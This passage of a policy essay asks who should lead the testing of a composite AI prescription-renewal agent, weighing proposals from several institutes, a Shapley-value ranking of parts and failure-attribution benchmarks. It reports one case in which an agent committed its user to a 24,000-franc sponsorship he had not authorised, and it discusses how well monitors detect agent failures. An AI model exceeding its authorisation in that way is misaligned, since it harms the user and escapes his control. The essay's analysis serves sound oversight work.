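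If the law placed heavy duties on marketplaces, some skill authors would move to sites without checks or share their files directly. Integrators and deployers would still have to decide whether to install those files, so a duty on them would be harder to avoid. C could ship the prescription agent with a fixed list of approved skills and require the clinics to ask before adding another. C would then test the agent with the new skill and refuse the skill if the agent stopped asking about other medicines. The skill's author would not have to do anything, so C would also avoid the problem device makers have when drug companies won't cooperate. The clinics would have fewer skills and would have to wait for new ones, and C would probably charge them for the testing.

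## Rival rules for choosing the lead evaluator, tested on one agent

If Company C tests every skill before the clinics install it, C is acting as the lead evaluator of the prescription agent. C has this role by contract, and a different contract could have given it to the clinics or an outside firm. Nonprofits, researchers and a government agency have proposed more general ways to assign this role, and the FDA's system for combination products suggests another. Several of the proposals are about where regulators should look or who should be responsible for harm, so turning them into rules about testing takes some interpretation.

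### The company that trained the model

The Future Society, the nonprofit that criticised Europe's draft standards, emphasises the role of model developers. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the group's research, Staes-Polet argues that they bear "a particular responsibility" because of their resources and technical expertise. This does not make Company A the lead evaluator. Integrators and deployers keep their own duties, and the work becomes more specific along the chain. The model developer maps the broad ways a model could cause harm, others turn these into scenarios, and the deployer may only have to fill in a form.

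A rule could go further and put A in charge of the whole evaluation. The best argument for this is that if A trains its model to question an empty tool result, every agent built on the model becomes safer, including agents whose makers never considered the problem. A probably also employs more people who know how to test AI than C and the clinics combined.

A lacks knowledge of the particular agent. It has no reason to know that B's database lists only generic names, or that the clinics let the agent write to the pharmacy. Suppose A has 5,000 business customers and testing each customer's agent takes 1,000 simulated cases. Every model update would then require five million cases. A might afford the computing, but someone would still have to write the cases and decide the right answers for prescriptions, loans and parking permits.

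Two of The Future Society's own staff, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), regard the limits of a developer's duty as unsettled. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, they ask what exactly a developer must do when it considers "foreseeable" uses of its model in agents, and whether it bears any responsibility for risks that arise only when agents interact and no single output is harmful. The apixaban failure is similar, except that the model interacts with a tool rather than another agent.

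### The finished agent and its maker

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that FDA-style review best suits finished applications, where a regulator can most practically check whether a product is safe and works. To review a foundation model in the same way, testers would have to identify in advance all the harm it might do in any product. The institute doubts that this is possible and suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle systemic risk instead.

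It would still require developers to document their models, including the training data, because evaluators of applications need that information. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* mentions drug master files as a possible template, and the FDA later proposed a similar file for models.

The institute also wants regulators to test benefits as well as safety, which is much easier with a finished product. A trial of the prescription agent could show whether patients get their blood thinner on time, which no benchmark of A's model can do. A regulator might reasonably accept a few more errors from an agent that prevented many missed doses.

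This rule is strong because a company that can't sell its agent without approval will produce the evidence the regulator requires. A company that risks only a fine may treat it as a business cost. But the institute finds that the FDA's power drops considerably once a product is on the market. That is a serious weakness for agents, since A, B, C and the clinics can all change the prescription agent the day after a regulator approves it. The AI Now Institute's earlier memo on the discussion behind the report, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, also shows that the experts weren't unanimous.

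A rule about where to evaluate doesn't determine who must do it. The FDA's ideas for medical devices built on generative AI would have the device maker do it. Burgess (2026) argues for the same choice on more theoretical grounds in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, using Promise Theory, a method for analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic principle is that no part can promise anything on behalf of another. Whoever receives a result therefore decides whether to accept it, and is responsible for that decision.

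In an agent, most results go to what Burgess calls the wrapper, which is roughly the scaffold. The wrapper determines whether to act on the model's text and whether to use the data a tool returns. Burgess holds that the wrapper should reject false results from a tool. On this view, C is responsible for everything its scaffold accepts from A and B.

Burgess writes about responsibility for harm, but a duty to test follows fairly naturally, because C can't sensibly choose which results to accept until it has seen how the model and the tool behave. He also observes that a recipient can protect itself by getting the same service from several suppliers. C could query two drug databases and refer the case to a clinician if the results differed. A second database that recognised brand names would have caught the Advil problem.

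The argument works less well for results that look normal, such as the tool's ambiguous empty list. Burgess's principle also has no clear stopping point. The clinics receive the agent from C, and the patient receives the renewal from the clinics. Burgess gives the end user "the final responsibility" for using the chain of services at all, but a man with a sore knee can't evaluate the agent that renews his blood thinner.

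Courts can divide fault among several parties instead of choosing one. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has long done this by considering who controlled an action, who authorised it and what each party could foresee. California has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves solely on the ground that it acted autonomously.

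One of Yao's cases, taken from a *New York Times* report, shows how this could work. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the agent to contact people but not to commit him to a large payment. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what Heyneman had authorised.

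The same method could help a court divide the blame for the apixaban renewal, and C would hold most of the relevant log. But the court would act only after the patient had bled. If four parties each expect a quarter of the blame, each may leave the testing to the other three, so sharing liability doesn't remove the need for a lead evaluator.

### Outside evaluators and duties by role

C wants to sell its agent, so its judgment of its own tests is doubtful. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues for independent evaluation and compares the field with financial auditing. Auditors have common standards, accreditation and rules against having a stake in the company they examine, which AI evaluators mostly don't have yet.

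Shea Brown, who runs the evaluation firm BABL AI, told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to test. If a company hasn't built the means for repeatable tests, an outside auditor can at best attack the agent or test small components and then conclude, "given the sum, we think it's probably safe to use". An auditor working this way could easily have approved the prescription agent, since the model and the database each passed their own tests.

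Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says clients always need help defining what good performance means. Tailoring an evaluation to the client suits an agent with unusual duties, but it is slow and makes results hard to compare across firms. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, says auditors will never look entirely impartial while the companies they examine pay them. He wants accreditation bodies to supervise the auditors.

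Liability is also unsettled when a system passes an independent evaluation and then hurts someone. An outside firm could run or review C's tests, and it would have less reason than Doctronic had to prefer a flattering way of counting agreement. But it would need full access to the agent and insurance against its own mistakes to take responsibility for the whole evaluation. Brown would like insurance designed for the profession.

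The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends dividing the work by role among model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers, deployers and end users. Deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. The framework advises them to use contracts to settle what outside suppliers owe them, and to reconsider the deployment if the contracts leave a gap.

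The framework recommends testing whole workflows, repeatedly and in realistic conditions. One of its case studies covers an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company, that answered questions about the company's business. The company identified data leaks as the main risk, and an outside consultancy, Knovel Engineering, designed and ran the tests, which covered seven user accounts and four subject areas. Knovel logged in with restricted accounts, asked indirect questions about forbidden areas and compared the answers with those an authorised user received. The tests relied on the company's knowledge of which leaks would matter and the consultancy's knowledge of how to look for them.

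IMDA also covers changes in more detail than the other proposals. It says a deployer should decide in advance which events trigger a review, such as a model update, a modified tool, a new business use or worsening results. Minor changes like prompt refinements can get a light review, while a new model may need a full one. Matching the review to the size of the change is a sensible way to save effort, but size is a poor guide to a change's effects. The clinic manager's readability skill was a few lines of text, but it removed the question about other medicines.

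Sharing duties by role uses what each party knows and can work well between companies of similar strength. But the clinics have little power over A's contract terms and may not know which questions to ask. IMDA's advice to limit an agent or choose another supplier helps only if the deployer notices what the contracts omit.

### The part that causes the most failures

The FDA gives the lead on a combination product to the center that regulates the part contributing most to the product's intended effect. That test wouldn't single out one part of the prescription agent, which needs both its model and its scaffold to renew any prescription. Evaluators are also looking mainly for failures, so a similar rule for agents could make the supplier of the part that contributes most to failures the lead evaluator.

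To apply this rule, C could replace each part with a trusted substitute. A pharmacist does the model's work, a hand-checked list of drugs replaces B's database, and a clinician applying the referral rules replaces C's scaffold. C then puts the real parts back in every possible combination and runs 1,000 simulated requests through each version. A failure is a renewal that should have gone to a clinician first. These results are invented:

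| Real parts in the agent | Failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Model | 3 |
| Tool | 4 |
| Scaffold | 5 |
| Model and tool | 20 |
| Model and scaffold | 8 |
| Tool and scaffold | 6 |
| Model, tool and scaffold | 40 |

The model and the tool perform badly together because the model treats an empty list from the tool as a sign that there is no problem. A pharmacist in the model's place would notice that the list had nothing on Advil. The real scaffold makes the results worse because it lets through many cases that a clinician would have stopped.

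One way to rank the parts is to add each real part on its own to the trusted version and count the failures it adds. The model adds 1, the tool adds 2 and the scaffold adds 3, so C would lead.

Another way is to start with the real agent and replace a single part. A trusted model cuts failures from 40 to 6, a drop of 34. A trusted tool cuts them by 32 and a trusted scaffold by 20. The model now ranks first and the scaffold last, so A would lead.

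The two rankings use different halves of the table, and neither contains a mistake. They differ because most of the failures occur only when more than one part is faulty. Adding any one real part to the trusted system therefore causes few failures, while replacing any one part of the real agent with a trusted one prevents many. The failures prevented by each replacement add up to 86, although the real agent has only 38 more failures than the trusted version, because a failure that several replacements would each prevent is counted several times. Prevor and the FDA had a similar disagreement over how much of a skin wash's effect came from rinsing.

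Hu and colleagues measure each party's causal contribution by removing that party, as in the ranking that puts the model first. But they require the final shares of responsibility to add up to the whole. If the parties' foreseeable contributions don't account for everything, the remainder falls on institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards, certification or monitoring.

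The Shapley value makes the parts' contributions sum to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains when several people cooperate. Applying it to the agent means adding the real parts one by one in every possible order, recording how many failures each part adds, and averaging each part's figure across all the orders.

| Order of adding real parts | Added by model | Added by tool | Added by scaffold |
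|---|---|---|---|
| Model, tool, scaffold | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| Model, scaffold, tool | 1 | 32 | 5 |
| Tool, model, scaffold | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Tool, scaffold, model | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| Scaffold, model, tool | 3 | 32 | 3 |
| Scaffold, tool, model | 34 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 14.8 | 14.3 | 8.8 |

Each row adds up to the 38 extra failures, as do the averages, apart from rounding. On this measure A leads, just ahead of B. The method treats the parts evenly and doesn't depend on where the tester starts, so it is a fair way to divide the failures among them.

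It is less suitable for choosing a lead evaluator, because the model and the tool differ by only half a failure per 1,000 requests. If the version with a trusted model had failed 8 times instead of 6, the averages would be 14.2 for the model and 14.7 for the tool, and B would lead. That difference could arise by chance, since about one test in four will show 8 or more failures if the true rate is 6 per 1,000.

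The lead can also move after a successful repair. Suppose B starts returning a separate code for unknown drug names. Failures fall from 20 to 7 with the real model and tool, and from 40 to 10 for the whole agent, while the other results stay the same. The averages become 2.7 for the model, 2.2 for the tool and 3.2 for the scaffold. C would take over the lead from A, although neither had changed anything.

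B's repair removed three-quarters of the agent's failures, but the tool didn't rank first in any of the three original rankings. The part that contributes most to failures isn't necessarily the easiest to fix, and its supplier isn't necessarily the best at testing the whole agent. In this case, A would lead the evaluation without knowing anything about drug names.

Just picking the lead would take 8,000 simulated requests and a trusted substitute for every part. An agent with ten parts would have 1,024 versions to test. The rule's main attraction is that it would put someone who understands the most troublesome part in charge, which works well if one part clearly causes most of the trouble. But if a company used a sound scaffold and a sound model with a badly outdated drug database, it would be clear without the Shapley value that the experts should examine the database.

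### Tracing a failure from the log

After a real failure, an investigator usually can't swap parts at will and may have only a log. Researchers call the search for the responsible part failure attribution. Their results matter whichever rule is used to choose the lead evaluator, because that evaluator has to find out what went wrong before anyone can repair it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. The task is to read a log and identify that agent and step. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the runs come from teams that the program CaptainAgent generated, and 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed.

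According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the benchmark's creators tried three strategies: giving a language model the whole log, going through the log step by step, and repeatedly halving the section being searched. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the reported step-level accuracy as 25.5 percent for one group of runs and 8.8 percent for the other.

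Later methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) describes a search that follows how the steps in a log depend on one another. On the generated teams, it found the responsible agent in 68.0 percent of runs and the exact step in 46.0 percent. On the hand-designed system, it found them in 73.0 and 29.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the models tested without such a method, found the step in 38.8 percent of runs on the generated teams and 18.9 percent on the hand-designed system. That model dates from 2025, so current models may be more accurate, but a method that misses the step more than half the time is a weak basis for assigning a legal duty.

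The labels are also a problem, because someone has to decide which step was decisive. A successor, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this guesswork by planting the errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's creators inserted a controlled error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. They therefore know what caused each failure. But planted errors may be easier to isolate than natural ones, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs still have several acceptable answers.

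Naagarajan and Streif question whether high scores show any understanding of the failure. In simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, always naming the last step, without reading the log, matched the labels 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of the agents had given up before finishing, and by convention the label for such a failure goes on the point where the agent stopped.

The researchers then replayed the runs to find steps that had actually made the task impossible. In each run, they looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer succeed. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. In the rest, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped. A rule that chooses the lead evaluator by the decisive error therefore couldn't be applied to about nine in ten failures, at least for tasks like these.

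A monitor must also detect that a run has failed. In the same study, the best single signal came from comparing the model's internal activity with activity from successful runs. With this signal, the monitor ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model judging the transcripts did no better than chance. If this holds for other agents, an integrator using a closed model will usually lack the best signal, because the developer usually doesn't share the model's internal activity.

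Better logs help with attribution. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark, TraceElephant, in which investigators did up to 76.5 percent better with complete records, including what each agent had received, than with outputs alone. C should therefore keep every prompt and tool result from the prescription agent, and an outside evaluator needs access to them.

*TelemetrySuffBench* also distinguishes the origin of a failure from the event that activates it and from the first visible deviation. In the apixaban case, the origin is a database without brand names, the activating event is the patient's mention of Advil, and the first visible deviation is the model's statement that there is no interaction. An investigator who blamed the model's statement would send the problem to A and miss the gap in B's database.

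Who&When covers which agent and which step failed, but not whether the model, the tool or the scaffold caused the failure. The model writes nearly every step in the log, including steps where it is following a bad instruction from C, so an accurate step label can still point to the wrong company. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* summarises a review of more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems. The review found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as errors by individual models.

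### How the rules compare

The table applies each rule to the prescription agent.

| Rule | Knowledge | Control | Cost | Incentive | When a part changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model developer leads | Knows the model but not the clinics' cases | Can improve every agent on its model, but not B's tool | Low for shared abilities, very high for every agent | Weak, since C is a small customer | Knows about its own updates only |
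| A regulator approves the finished agent | Depends on what C submits | Can keep the agent off the market | A full review before each launch | Strong before sale | Approval may no longer fit, and the regulator has less power |
| The wrapper's maker answers for what it accepts | Sees every prompt and tool result, but few outcomes | Can change the scaffold or replace a supplier | One agent's tests, repeated by every integrator | Wants to sell, but pays for mistakes if liable | Can retest if it learns of the change |
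| An independent evaluator leads | Depends on the access it gets | Can only refuse approval | New tests for each client | More impartial, though the client pays | Needs a new contract or continuous access |
| Duties follow roles, with the deployer accountable | Potentially complete, if everyone shares | Spread across all parties | Many contracts and some duplicate work | Each party may rely on the others | Works if contracts require notice and review |
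| The supplier of the most harmful part leads | Deep knowledge of one part | Can repair one part | Many tests just to choose the lead | Every supplier disputes the ranking | The lead itself may change |

C is the best single choice for this agent. Only C sees how the agent combines the model's text with the tool's data, and it can act on what it finds without anyone's permission. It could start referring empty results to a clinician the same day, whereas A would have to retrain a model and an outside evaluator would have to persuade someone else to make the fix.

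C is also easy to identify as the lead, because everyone knows who assembled the product. Europe's same-provider test similarly relies on who developed the model and the system. A regulator can name C before anyone runs a test, whereas the rule based on failures needs an evaluation's results to decide who should lead that evaluation.

C's incentive is the weak point. Making C liable would help, but a small company that expects one serious case to bankrupt it has little more to lose from a second. An independent reviewer who can examine individual cases would be a better check, and wouldn't have to design every test from scratch. C also needs A and B to tell it about changes, and the clinics to tell it what happened to patients. A rule that named C without giving it a right to this information would mostly make C a convenient party to blame.

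A should still lead the evaluation of abilities that carry over to every agent built on its model, such as breaking into computer systems. C would then test whether its own permissions are tight enough to contain those abilities. This resembles The Future Society's position that the model developer should handle broad risks and those further along the chain should handle specific scenarios.

Choosing C as the lead evaluator assumes that a separate C exists. When a person connects OpenClaw to a model, adds a dozen skills from ClawHub and gives it access to a bank account, that person is the integrator, the deployer and the end user. Burgess's argument would make them responsible for everything the agent accepts, and the Singapore framework's contracts would be of little use to someone who clicks through standard terms. Regulators are unlikely to approve each home-made combination before its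 owner starts it. The practical choices are to limit what the agent can do by default, to have the marketplace and the agent's developers test common combinations, or to let the bank refuse payments that its customer hasn't confirmed. These measures would reduce the damage, but nobody would have evaluated that person's particular agent.
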